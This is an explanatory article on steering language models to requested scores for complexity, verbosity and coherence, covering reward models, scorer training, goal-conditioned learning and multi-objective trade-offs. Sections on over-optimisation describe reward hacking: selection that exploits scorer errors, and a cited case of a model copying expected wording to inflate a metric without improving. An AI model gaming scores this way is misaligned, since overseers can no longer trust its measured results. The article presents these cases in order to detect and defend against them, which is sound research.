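# Steering language models toward several requested scores at inference time, and measuring whether the goal was met

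## What it means to ask a language model for a set of scores

A language model is a neural network that generates text in response to a prompt. Users often care about several qualities of the response at once, and more of a quality is not always better. A newcomer to a subject may want a detailed explanation in simple words, while a specialist may want a short and technical one. Users can state such preferences precisely by choosing a score for each quality on a numerical scale. Steering toward requested scores means getting the model to produce a response that receives those scores.

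An objective is a quality that is scored separately. A scorer is any function that gives a response a number on one objective. It can be a trained model, a second language model acting as judge, or a rule such as a word count. The goal vector, G, contains the scores the user asks for, and the score vector, r, contains the scores a response receives. The response model is the model whose output the user wants to steer, as distinct from other models that may score responses or rewrite prompts.

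### Sampling and training on human feedback

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, a program draws one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. For a response y to a prompt x:

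P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Because the program draws tokens at random, the same prompt can yield responses with different scores. A request for a given level of detail may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so success should be measured as a rate over many attempts. Drawing several responses and keeping the one closest to the requested scores is already a form of steering.

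A model trained only to predict web text makes a poor assistant. When Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, one such model, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then went on to executive orders and a treaty on plant varieties. Developers correct this with further training, a central part of which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start from a model that can follow instructions. People compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters, also called its weights, so that its responses receive higher rewards.

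A reward model is a scorer trained on human ratings or comparisons. The common version takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. When it learns from comparisons, the difference between two numbers determines how likely a person is to prefer response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A response that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance of being preferred, whether the scores are 3 and 2 or 103 and 102. Adding a constant to every score therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. This kind of scorer can rank responses, but "a score of 3" has no fixed meaning on its scale. Steering toward a particular score requires a scorer with an anchored scale, such as one trained on human ratings from 0 to 4.

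RLHF itself has no use for levels. In simplified form, it looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where the second term keeps the model from drifting too far in pursuit of reward, and a larger β holds it closer to where it began. Everything that people liked or disliked about a response, from its tone to its thoroughness, ends up in the single reward. Nakamura, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs on a Budget*, object that such a number often reflects the average annotator and can hide minority views. Length shows the effect well. Lambert notes that average users tend to like longer, more complete answers, and that RLHF tends to make models more verbose for this reason, though not every user shares the preference. Someone who wants a two-line answer is then working against the training.

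### Reaching a score and raising a score

Suppose a model produces three responses to one prompt, with verbosity scores of 1, 3 and 4. A procedure that maximises verbosity selects the third. A user who asked for a score of 3 wants the second, and a 4 misses that goal by as much as a 2 would. To reach a goal g, a procedure should select the response whose score s has the smallest gap |s − g|.

Lambert's example of a thermostat has the same structure. The thermostat earns a reward of 1 when the room is within 2°F of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise, so it earns no more for a room at 80°F than for one at 60°F. The quantity to maximise is agreement with the target. Nakamura and colleagues likewise define their reward as a function of both G and r that is highest when the two match. Changing the request changes which response is best, even though every scorer stays the same.

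Requesting the highest possible score for an attribute such as coherence is the same as asking to maximise that attribute, so existing methods for raising scores apply directly. Those methods are not enough when the requested score is in the middle of the scale.

A method can be described as steering toward a "goal" without aiming at a particular score. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) steered a Llama 3 model toward a "goal state". They built this state by averaging a reward model's internal representations of highly rated responses. Complexity rose by 21.6% over a fine-tuned baseline. This helps users who want more complexity, but a goal state built from top-rated examples gives them no way to request a complexity score of 1.

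### A running example

Nakamura and colleagues use "How do I start my own company?" as a sample prompt in the instructions for their prompt-rewriting model. Three of their objectives are scored from 0 to 4. The table below describes the end points of each scale and lists the requested scores in the last column.

| Objective | A score of 0 | A score of 4 | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | General knowledge that anyone with basic language skills could write | Advanced expertise in the subject | 1 |
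| Verbosity | The bare essentials or less | Extensive elaboration, examples or extra information | 3 |
| Coherence | Illogical or impossible to understand | Highly organised and easy to follow | 4 |

G = (1, 3, 4), in the order of the table. A fitting response would explain registration, money and first customers at some length, in everyday words and a clear order. It would leave out the tax treatment of share classes.

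Suppose the goal is (1, 3, 4), where the first score is complexity and the second is verbosity. A system that added up the three scores would rank a response at (4, 4, 4) highest, even though it overshoots complexity by three points and verbosity by one. A response at (2, 3, 4) misses only on complexity, by one point. Some reasonable measures would count that as a failure and others as a near success. Three objectives with five levels each allow 125 different goal vectors, and some of them are odd. For example, (4, 0, 4) would require advanced expertise, perfectly organised, in almost no words. A score vector is reachable if the model can produce a response with those scores for the given prompt, using the available means of steering. Not all 125 are guaranteed to be reachable.

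### Changing the request and leaving the model alone

Training a separate copy of the model for each of 125 requests would be impractical. The alternative is to steer the model at inference time, when people use the finished model, keeping its parameters the same for every user's request.

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts training-free methods by when they intervene. Some edit the prompt before generation, others adjust the choice of tokens during generation, and the rest filter or revise the finished text. One advantage the survey lists is that developers can switch objectives without retraining. Many of the methods also work on commercial models whose parameters outsiders cannot access, although those that act during generation often need access to the model's internals.

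Steering at inference time moves part of the work from training to each request. The main tests by Nakamura and colleagues allowed 128 rewritten prompts for every original one. Someone also has to build the scorers, even if the response model needs no further training. Whether this takes less work than fine-tuning depends on how many different goals people ask for and how often.

Commercial products already offer a coarse version of the idea. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists four style qualities that users can set to "more" or "less": warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. The default setting, mentioned in Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, adds a third level for each. The levels are relative, so a user can ask for a warmer tone than usual but not for a warmth of 3 on some scale. According to OpenAI's description,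 the "less warm" setting should also leave the response's length and completeness unchanged. Developers using GPT-5 models can similarly set verbosity to low, medium or high, which influences the level of detail without imposing a hard limit.

### Goals as inputs: the debt to robotics

The idea that a user supplies a goal and the system then reaches it comes from reinforcement learning. An agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and its policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Ordinarily, one reward function defines one task. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning gives the policy a goal as a second input and makes the reward depend on that goal, so a single policy can serve many tasks. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) took this design from Schaul and colleagues (2015) and applied it to a robot arm that moves an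 object to whatever position the goal specifies.

A goal usually counts as reached when the result is within some tolerance of it. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) defines the reward as 1 if d(φ(s), g) ≤ ε and 0 otherwise, where φ(s) is the features of the state that matter to the goal g, d is a measure of distance, and ε is the tolerance. For language models, the scorers correspond to φ, their output r to φ(s), and the target G to g. If all scores are whole numbers and d is the largest gap on any objective, any tolerance below 1 requires an exact match.

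*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) sets tolerances for a range of simulated robot tasks. An arm pushing a box succeeds if the box ends up within 5 cm of the target. In the full version of a task with a robotic hand and a block, the block must be both within 1 cm of its target position and within 0.1 radian of its target rotation. When the task is to place five fingertips, a mean distance under 1 cm is enough, so one finger can miss by more if the others land closer. A user requesting several scores for a text has the same choice between requiring that each objective be met separately and letting a good result on one make up for a poor result on another. The software for these tasks records a "desired goal" and an "achieved goal", which correspond to G and r.

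Strict goals make learning difficult because an agent that never reaches its goal never receives an informative reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues address this by storing each attempt with its original goal and again with a goal that the attempt did achieve. In their example, a hockey shot that passes to the right of the net would have scored if the net had been further to the right. They tested the method on a puzzle in which the agent must flip a row of bits into a target pattern. A standard algorithm could solve rows of up to 13 bits without relabelled goals and up to 50 with them.

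The trick also applies to text. If a model is asked for scores of (1, 3, 4) and its response scores (2, 3, 4), that response exactly meets a request for (2, 3, 4).

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, explicitly treat instruction following as a problem of reaching a goal. The instruction is the goal, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the language model is the policy. Training alternates between two phases. The model first generates responses, with fairly random sampling so that they vary. A script then replaces each instruction that the response failed to meet with one that it does meet, and the model trains on the corrected pairs. The researchers suggest that a reward model's score could supply the new instruction, which would then request a score level in words, for example "give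 me an answer that ranks about 75% in training data".

The experiments tested only part of this suggestion. The script checked only whether the answer to a reasoning problem was correct, so the goal had just two possible values. Across 12 reasoning tasks, the method outperformed PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, by 11.2%, and a method that learns from correct answers alone by 32.6%. The result supports relabelling as a way to learn from failures, but it doesn't show whether a model can hit an intermediate score on request. The method also changes the model's parameters, so only its framing of the problem carries over to inference-time steering.

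The analogy with robotics is weakest in measurement. A simulator records the exact position of the block, but a scorer has to estimate the verbosity of a response, and scorers make mistakes. A response can match G perfectly according to the scorers and still seem long-winded to its reader.

### The order of the work

The first step is to build the scorers and check them against human judgement. The user then states the goal, including which objectives take priority if they conflict. This may require weights or thresholds in addition to the goal vector. Choosing a measure of success comes next, before any steering, because a method tuned to produce exact matches may select different responses from one tuned to keep the gaps between requested and measured scores small.

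It also makes sense to test whether a goal is reachable before steering toward it. Nakamura and colleagues drew goals at random for the three objectives of the running example and allowed the model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct one response. The best of their methods matched all three requested scores in 2.33% of trials. We can't tell from that figure alone how many misses were due to weak steering and how many to goals that no method could have met. Once a goal is known to be reachable, it makes sense to steer toward it and compare methods. The last step is to find out which objective missed, in which direction, and whether the push that corrected one score moved another.

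## Choosing the objectives and building the scorers

A requested score has a clear meaning only if people can tell the levels of the scale apart and a scorer can reproduce their ratings. Some qualities meet only the first condition. For example, people largely agree on whether a response is correct, but a small trained scorer has trouble reproducing their ratings.

### Five attributes rated from 0 to 4

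Two public datasets supply most of the ratings used in the running example. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) built *HelpSteer* by generating four responses to each of 10,459 prompts. About 200 contractors rated the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. After quality checks, 37,120 responses remained, each rated by one person. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) has 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it when the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points.

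The rating guidelines determine what a score means. Verbosity depends on what the prompt calls for as well as on length. In one HelpSteer2 example, the prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets a verbosity of 0, while the eight-word answer "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets a 2.

Complexity is defined less consistently. HelpSteer's introduction describes it as intellectual depth, but its rating guidelines focus mainly on vocabulary and sentence structure. Nakamura and colleagues trained their complexity scorer on these ratings, then described complexity to their prompt-rewriting model as depth and specialised knowledge. A response that explains an advanced idea in plain words could fit that description and still get a low score.

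The table shows how far raters agreed in HelpSteer2, along with the average score for each attribute and its correlation with helpfulness. The measure of agreement is quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two ratings, so a gap of four levels counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

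| Attribute | Kappa, first round | Kappa, final data | Average score | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 2.87 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 2.96 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 3.64 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 1.70 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 2.00 | 0.06 |

Agreement rose because the team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and kept only the three ratings closest to each other. They also discarded responses whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points, which favours agreement on helpfulness and on any attribute correlated with it. Most responses score near the top for coherence, and kappa tends to be low when ratings vary so little.

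The correlations help with choosing objectives. Correctness and helpfulness are so strongly correlated that a request for correctness 1 and helpfulness 4 would be nearly contradictory. Verbosity is barely correlated with helpfulness, so requesting low or medium verbosity need not make the response worse. However, these correlations depend on the responses in the dataset. In the original HelpSteer, whose responses came from a weaker model, the correlation with helpfulness was 0.26 for verbosity and 0.63 for coherence.

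Nakamura and colleagues kept complexity, verbosity and coherence. They dropped helpfulness and correctness because the scorers for those two were noisy and less grounded in objective features of the response. Human raters agreed most on helpfulness and correctness, so the weakness probably lies in the scorers. Checking a fact takes knowledge from outside the text, and the scorers were small models with about 400 million parameters.

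Rare score levels cause problems even when the objective is well chosen. Verbosity in HelpSteer2 has a standard deviation of 0.76, so scores of 0 and 4 are more than 2.6 standard deviations from the average, and a scorer's training data contains few examples of either. Nakamura and colleagues drew their goals evenly from the whole scale, so about two in five of their verbosity goals were 0 or 4.

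### Training a scorer on rated levels

When ratings exist, training a scorer can be an ordinary classification problem. Nakamura and colleagues used about 55,000 rated responses from the two datasets and trained a separate copy of ModernBERT, a language model suited to classifying text, for each attribute. The verbosity scorer works in three steps:

1. The model reads the prompt and the response and produces one number for each level from 0 to 4.
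2. A standard function called softmax turns the five numbers into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −log(probability of the level that the rater chose).

If the rater chose 3, the loss is 0.69 when the model gives that level a probability of 0.5, and 0.22 when the probability is 0.8. After training, the most probable level is the score.

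This loss ignores the order of the levels. If the right answer is 3 and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is the same whether the model puts the remaining 0.5 on level 2 or level 0. Regression avoids this by predicting a single number and penalising the square of its distance from the rating. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained such a scorer to predict all five attributes at once. But regression predicts an average, which may be a level no rater would choose. If half the raters would give a response 1 and half would give it 3, the best prediction is 2.

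A decimal output can also be converted back into a probability for each level. Wang and colleagues scale the output to a number r between 0 and 1 and use a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve confined to that range, with parameters 24r and 24(1 − r). The probability of each level is the area under the curve within that level's interval. An output of 3.0 gives an r of 0.75 and a curve with a standard deviation of about a third of a level. A procedure can then choose a response that is almost certainly a 3 over one on the border between 2 and 3.

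### Training a scorer on pairs

Ratings on a fixed scale are not always available. For three political objectives, left, centre and right, Nakamura and colleagues used pairs of texts from different political communities on Reddit. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model, the standard name for the preference formula from the introduction. For each pair, the loss is

−log P(winner preferred to loser)

Training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction, and nothing limits how high or low they can go.

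The team therefore converted the roughly normal distribution of scores into a uniform one, with a scale from 0 to 5. One way to do this is to calculate

u = Φ((s − μ) / σ)

where s is the raw score, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation over a reference set of texts, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. Multiplying u by 6 and dropping the decimals gives a level from 0 to 5. A text with an average score has u = 0.5 and lands on level 3. A text one standard deviation above average has u = 0.84 and lands on level 5.

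These levels are ranks, so a "left" score of 3 means that the text scored higher than about half of the reference texts. However, Nakamura and colleagues described a 3 to their prompt-rewriting model as slight alignment with the left and a 0 as an apolitical text. The conversion to levels does not ensure that the two definitions agree. The scorer may also learn other differences between the communities in the training pairs, such as slang or favourite topics.

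Bradley-Terry scores are fitted to comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so their zero point can shift from one prompt to the next, as Wang and colleagues point out in HelpSteer2. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another, and applying the same conversion to every prompt cannot fix this.

The two kinds of training produce scorers that rank responses about equally well. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared them using ratings and preferences for the same prompts and responses. On RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer ranks the better of two responses higher, regression on helpfulness alone reached 93.0% and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model reached 91.5%. Weighting each pair by the strength of the preference raised the Bradley-Terry model to 92.7%. Training the regression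 model further on weighted pairs gave the best result, 94.1%. RewardBench does not test whether the scores themselves are accurate.

### Rules and language-model judges

Some objectives need no training. A word count is exact, and the Flesch-Kincaid grade estimates the years of US schooling that a text requires:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) chose rules of this kind for their study of text rewriting, so that a scorer's mistakes could not be mistaken for steering errors. To put different measures on a common scale, they rescaled the middle 95% of each measure's values in the source texts to run from 0 to 1. If that range for length were 50 to 450 words, a text of 250 words would score 0.5.

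A rule measures only what is in its formula. "Shares vest over four years with a cliff at year one" has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 1.6, but someone starting a first company may not know what vesting or a cliff is. Word count also misses things, since it would place both answers to the question about religious comments at the bottom of the verbosity scale.

The third option is to use a language model as a judge. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses one to score attributes from a definition, sampling it several times to make the result more stable. The main advantage is that a developer can add an objective by writing a definition. In that design, the judge receives all the candidate responses together, which helps it compare them but may make a response's score depend on the other candidates.

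Judges also make errors. The order of two responses can change the verdict, and Wang and colleagues cite a position bias of 25% to 75% for early GPT-4 and Claude judges, compared with about 5% among their human raters. A judge's knowledge also matters when the objective is correctness. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4-0613, a 2023 model, had produced wrong reference answers to 13 of 30 questions in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Current models are much stronger, but the judge must still be checked against human ratings for each new definition.

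### How many levels a scale can support

A finer scale lets users be more precise only if the scorer can tell the extra levels apart. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. People and six language models scored the same 150 items on each scale, and the two groups agreed most closely on the 0–5 scale.

A scale with five or six levels hides some real differences between responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But a comparison can show that one response is slightly better without showing where either belongs on a finer scale. A scorer trained on ratings should start with about five levels, though a rule such as a word count can support hundreds.

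### What scorer errors do to the results

Suppose that a scorer assigns the true level 80% of the time on each of three objectives, and that its errors are independent. Even if every response has exactly the requested qualities, all three scores will match the request in only

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

of trials. Perfect steering would show a goal completion of about 51%. To raise that ceiling to 90%, the scorer would need to be right about 96.5% of the time on each objective. Errors that tend to fall on the same responses do less damage, with a ceiling of up to 80%. If they never coincide, the ceiling drops to 40%.

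Errors can also turn a miss into an apparent success. Take a response that is one level too complex but right on verbosity and coherence. If the scorer reads one level too low 10% of the time, the chance of a false match is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 6.4%. That is small for a single response, but it grows quickly when a procedure draws many responses and keeps the one with the best scores. With 16 responses that all miss in this way, the chance that at least one appears to match is

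1 − 0.936¹⁶ ≈ 65%

In this example, the procedure would report success about two times in three without ever producing the requested response. A second scorer with the same accuracy but independent errors would accept the selected response only 6.4% of the time.

This is why the scorer that selects the responses should not be the only one used to evaluate them. In their experiments with several responses per prompt, Nakamura and colleagues used the same reference scorers to select the responses and to evaluate them. Their results with a single response avoid this particular inflation because the scorers had nothing to select.

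### Systematic bias and over-optimisation

Averaging over many trials reduces a scorer's random errors but not its consistent biases. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of responses where surface features such as length, formatting or confidence can mislead a scorer. On a set built from human votes, in which style conflicts with the preferred answer, the models picked the preferred response 32.8% of the time on average, below the 50% expected by chance. Reducing the models' dependence on such features raised accuracy to 50.8%.

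The bias carries over to any model the scorer steers. When Liu and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-4B against one of the uncorrected reward models, its average response grew from 274 to 331 words, while an independent judge's quality rating rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. With the corrected reward model, responses averaged 285 words and the rating was 4.53.

These reward models measure general quality, but a scorer for a single objective could have the same flaw. If a coherence scorer rewards length, a request for coherence 4 will also raise verbosity. An evaluator might then blame the steering method for a side effect that the scorer caused. Scoring verbosity separately may help. Wang and colleagues argue in HelpSteer2 that predicting verbosity explicitly teaches a reward model to distinguish length from quality.

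Over-optimisation occurs when optimising a flawed score keeps raising that score while the real quality stalls or falls. Selecting from a large number of responses is enough to cause it, even without retraining the model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that real quality inevitably improves and then declines under a broad class of selection methods. The theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) allows more outcomes: under its conditions, real quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once as the number of responses grows. The best number of responses therefore has to be found by measurement.

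The form of the error matters as well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every true score. It still ranks all responses correctly, so the error does no harm when the aim is the highest score, but it is serious when the aim is a requested level. If a verbosity scorer always scores responses one level too high, a user who asks for a 3 will get a 2.

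Rewriting a prompt can also raise a score without improving the response. *Optimizing the Score* describes a case from Wahi (2026) in which a changed prompt raised a measure of agreement between rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at finding defects.

### Reaching the score without changing the image

*ScoreDial* (Tang, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with intermediate scores in image generation. The study covered four attributes: the apparent slip resistance of a tyre tread, the visual complexity of a room, how appetising food looks and the translucency of soap. The researchers trained a scorer for each on between 100 and 479 human-rated images and requested values from 0.1 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

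They also trained an independent scorer on the same ratings, using a different underlying vision model, and did not use it for steering. For each method, they recorded the average error on the steering scorer and how much the independent scorer's output rose when the requested value went from 0.1 to 0.9. MPGD-flow, a rival method, adjusts the image during generation to bring the steering scorer's output closer to the requested value. ScoreDial makes similar corrections, but its image generator was also trained to take the requested value as an input.

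| Attribute | MPGD-flow: error on steering scorer | MPGD-flow: rise on independent scorer | ScoreDial: error on steering scorer | ScoreDial: rise on independent scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre slip resistance | 0.003 | −0.021 | 0.013 | 0.285 |
| Room complexity | 0.024 | 0.055 | 0.007 | 0.410 |
| Food appeal | 0.015 | 0.124 | 0.009 | 0.187 |
| Soap translucency | 0.013 | 0.078 | 0.007 | 0.452 |

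On tyres, MPGD-flow had the smaller error on the steering scorer, but the independent scorer measured no increase in slip resistance. When Tang and colleagues removed the learned input from ScoreDial and left only the corrections, its error stayed low on every attribute, but the increase measured by the independent scorer shrank by more than half.

Human judgments agreed with the independent scorer's results. Viewers compared rows of images with increasing requested values and chose ScoreDial's row over MPGD-flow's as the clearer progression in 95% of comparisons for tyres and 97% for soap. In a separate test, 15 people per attribute rated ScoreDial's images without knowing the requested values, and their average ratings rose as the requested values increased.

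Both methods calculate how each small change to the image would alter the steering scorer's output, which makes it easy to exploit the scorer's weaknesses. A procedure that selects among finished texts has much less control, so the gap may be smaller for language models. Still, the tyre result shows that a low error on the steering scorer does not prove that the attribute changed.

### A procedure for checking the scores

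The following checks cover the main ways in which a score can mislead.

1. Set aside some human ratings before training. Use them to measure how often each scorer finds the right level, separately for each level, and whether it reads consistently high or low. Multiplying the accuracies across objectives gives a rough ceiling for goal completion.

2. Build a second scorer on a different underlying model, preferably with ratings from different people. Keep it out of every choice that affects the output, including the selection of responses and the tuning of settings. Tang and colleagues used the same ratings for both of their scorers, which means that any mistakes in those ratings could affect both.

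3. Compare the two scorers as the number of candidate responses grows. If the match with the goal keeps improving on the steering scorer and stops improving on the other, further selection is exploiting errors. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a related test for methods that seek the highest score, checking how true quality varies with score rank on an audit set to decide how far to select.

4. Have people rate a sample of the selected responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, likewise recommends held-out human judgements because a high reward-model score is not sufficient. The raters should use the original guidelines and not know the requested scores. Tang and colleagues also showed 8 of their 40 images a second time to test whether each rater was consistent.

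5. Check correctness and helpfulness separately, even if they are not objectives. Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a wrong answer can still count as perfectly succinct, so a response can match a requested verbosity of 0 and be useless. This check can combine a strong language-model judge with human review, and should cover the same prompts with and without steering so that any loss of quality is visible.

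## Stating the goal and deciding what gives way when goals conflict

A user who wants several qualities at once can express this as weights, as thresholds on some objectives, or as a goal vector. The choice matters most when no available response has everything the user wants, because each form then leads to a different compromise.

### Three forms of request

A weight vector, w, contains one number per objective that expresses how much the objective counts. The procedure looks for the response with the highest weighted sum of scores:

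w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Weights set the exchange rate between objectives. With weights of 2 and 1, the user would give up as many as two points on the second objective to gain one point on the first. Few people can state their preferences this way. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) ask what a setting such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would even imply. Users also cannot request a specific score with weights. A positive weight on verbosity always favours the wordier response and a negative weight the terser one, so a verbosity of 3 can only be a by-product of the other objectives.

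A threshold is a minimum or maximum acceptable score. In the usual form, the user chooses one primary objective to maximise and sets thresholds for the rest:

maximise r₁ subject to r₂ ≥ b₂, …, rₙ ≥ bₙ

A user who sets thresholds on the secondary objectives doesn't have to decide how much of one score to trade for another, but must know what score is good enough on each. Thresholds can't rank two acceptable scores, and they don't determine which response to choose when every response misses at least one threshold.

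With a goal vector, the procedure minimises some distance d between the scores and G:

minimise d(r, G)

The user needs to understand each scale well enough to pick a level on it, even for objectives that hardly matter to them. G does not specify which objective matters most or whether overshooting is worse than falling short, so that information has to go into d.

In the running example, the request is (1, 3, 4) for complexity, verbosity and coherence. Weights of −1, 1 and 2 roughly fit this request because they favour low complexity and high verbosity and coherence, but they rank a response at (0, 4, 4) above one at (1, 3, 4), by 12 to 10. Maximising coherence with complexity at most 1 and verbosity at least 3 leaves those two responses tied, so only the goal vector identifies (1, 3, 4) as the best result.

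### The Pareto front

One score vector dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. For example, (3, 2) dominates (3, 1), but neither (3, 2) nor (2, 3) dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of achievable score vectors that no other achievable vector dominates. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) describes the front as a compact summary of the trade-offs, from which a user can choose after seeing what is possible.

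The definition assumes that higher scores are better, which is wrong when the goal is in the middle of a scale. If the user asks for (1, 3, 4), a response with exactly those scores is dominated by one that scores (4, 4, 4), so it would not be on the front. Replacing each score with its gap from the goal, and treating smaller gaps as better, fixes this. The requested response has gaps of (0, 0, 0) and dominates the other, which has gaps of (3, 1, 0). A response off this new front is a poor choice under any priorities, because another response is at least as close to the goal on every objective and closer on at least one.

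### What weighted sums leave out

Suppose a user wants high scores on two objectives, and the model can produce three responses, with scores of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1). All three are on the Pareto front. Each of the two extreme responses scores higher than (1, 1) on one objective and lower on the other.

No choice of weights gives (1, 1) the highest weighted sum. With a weight of w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the sums are 4w for (4, 0), 4(1 − w) for (0, 4) and 1 for (1, 1). Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so (4, 0) or (0, 4) always gets at least 2.

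On a graph of the two scores, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outward until it touches the last achievable point. Because (1, 1) lies below the segment that joins (4, 0) and (0, 4), the line always passes it before reaching one of the ends, so no weights select it. If the third vector had been (3, 3), equal weights of 0.5 would have selected it, with a sum of 3 against 2 for each of the others. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) states the general result for language models, which is that weighted sums recover only the points on convex parts of the front, where it bulges outward. *CRAFT* (2026), which tunes prompts for both task performance and low token cost, credits the result to Das and Dennis (1997).

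Equal changes in a weight can also have unequal effects, so a user who moves a weight from 0.5 to 0.6 has little idea how much the responses will change. In this example, raising w from 0 has no effect until it passes 0.5, when the selected response jumps from (0, 4) to (4, 0). Jiang and colleagues found a milder form of the problem when they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, using evenly spaced weights on summary quality and factual faithfulness. The largest step between neighbouring outcomes was on average 5.9 times the smallest. Spacing the weights according to the measured shape of the front cut the ratio to 2.9, though the ratio varied widely between batches of prompts.

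### One response or the average of many

Now suppose the model alternates between (4, 0) and (0, 4). Its average score vector is (2, 2), which dominates (1, 1). So (1, 1) can be the right choice only if the user cares about each response rather than only about the average.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, explain the two positions. If u(r) is the usefulness of a score vector and E stands for the average over many responses, a procedure can maximise

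u(E[r]) or E[u(r)]

The left-hand version averages the scores and then evaluates the result. It suits a company that processes thousands of videos a day and cares about average power use and speed. The right-hand version evaluates each outcome before averaging, which suits a patient who gets a treatment only once. The two versions always agree for weighted sums but can disagree for other measures, as the table shows for the largest shortfall from the ideal (4, 4), where lower is better.

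| Strategy | Largest shortfall of the average response | Average of each response's largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Always (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Alternate between (4, 0) and (0, 4) | 2 | 4 |

Mixing also explains why weighted sums are sometimes sufficient. Jiang and colleagues show that each point on the front can be selected by some set of weights when the objectives are averages over a model's random outputs, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model and under some technical conditions. Randomising fills in the dents in the front, so points such as (1, 1) are no longer on it.

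An average score is a reasonable target for an operator who serves many people and wants, say, moderate formality overall. It doesn't help a user who wants one answer with a specific score, because a system that alternates between verbosity 0 and verbosity 4 averages 2 without ever producing an answer that scores 2.

### Minimising the largest shortfall

Chebyshev scalarisation can select (1, 1) without any mixing. It compares each response with a reference point z, usually the best conceivable score on every objective, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

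minimise max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ)

With z = (4, 4) and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 4 for both (4, 0) and (0, 4) but only 3 for (1, 1), so the procedure selects (1, 1). It does so as long as neither weight is more than a third larger than the other. Beyond that, it selects the response that scores 4 on the more heavily weighted objective, so users can still express priorities through the weights.

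*Harmony Harness* (2026) uses this method to improve agent harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools and tasks. Its rule rejects a new version that improves one objective at the expense of the other. The paper also points out that reaching the dents in a front matters only if the objectives trade off. In one of its searches, the last generation contained a harness that was best on both objectives, so any sensible weights would have selected it.

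*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for allocation problems, found that a smoothed version of the method worked most reliably on strongly dented fronts. However, the method needs an ideal point, which the paper notes is often unavailable and has to be estimated during the search. A scale from 0 to 4 avoids this problem because its top is fixed, but a scorer trained only on comparisons has no fixed maximum.

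The largest shortfall also ignores every objective except the worst one. If the target is (4, 4), the responses (1, 1) and (1, 4) count as equally bad, although (1, 4) is better on the second objective and no worse on the first. A tie-breaker such as the sum of the shortfalls solves this.

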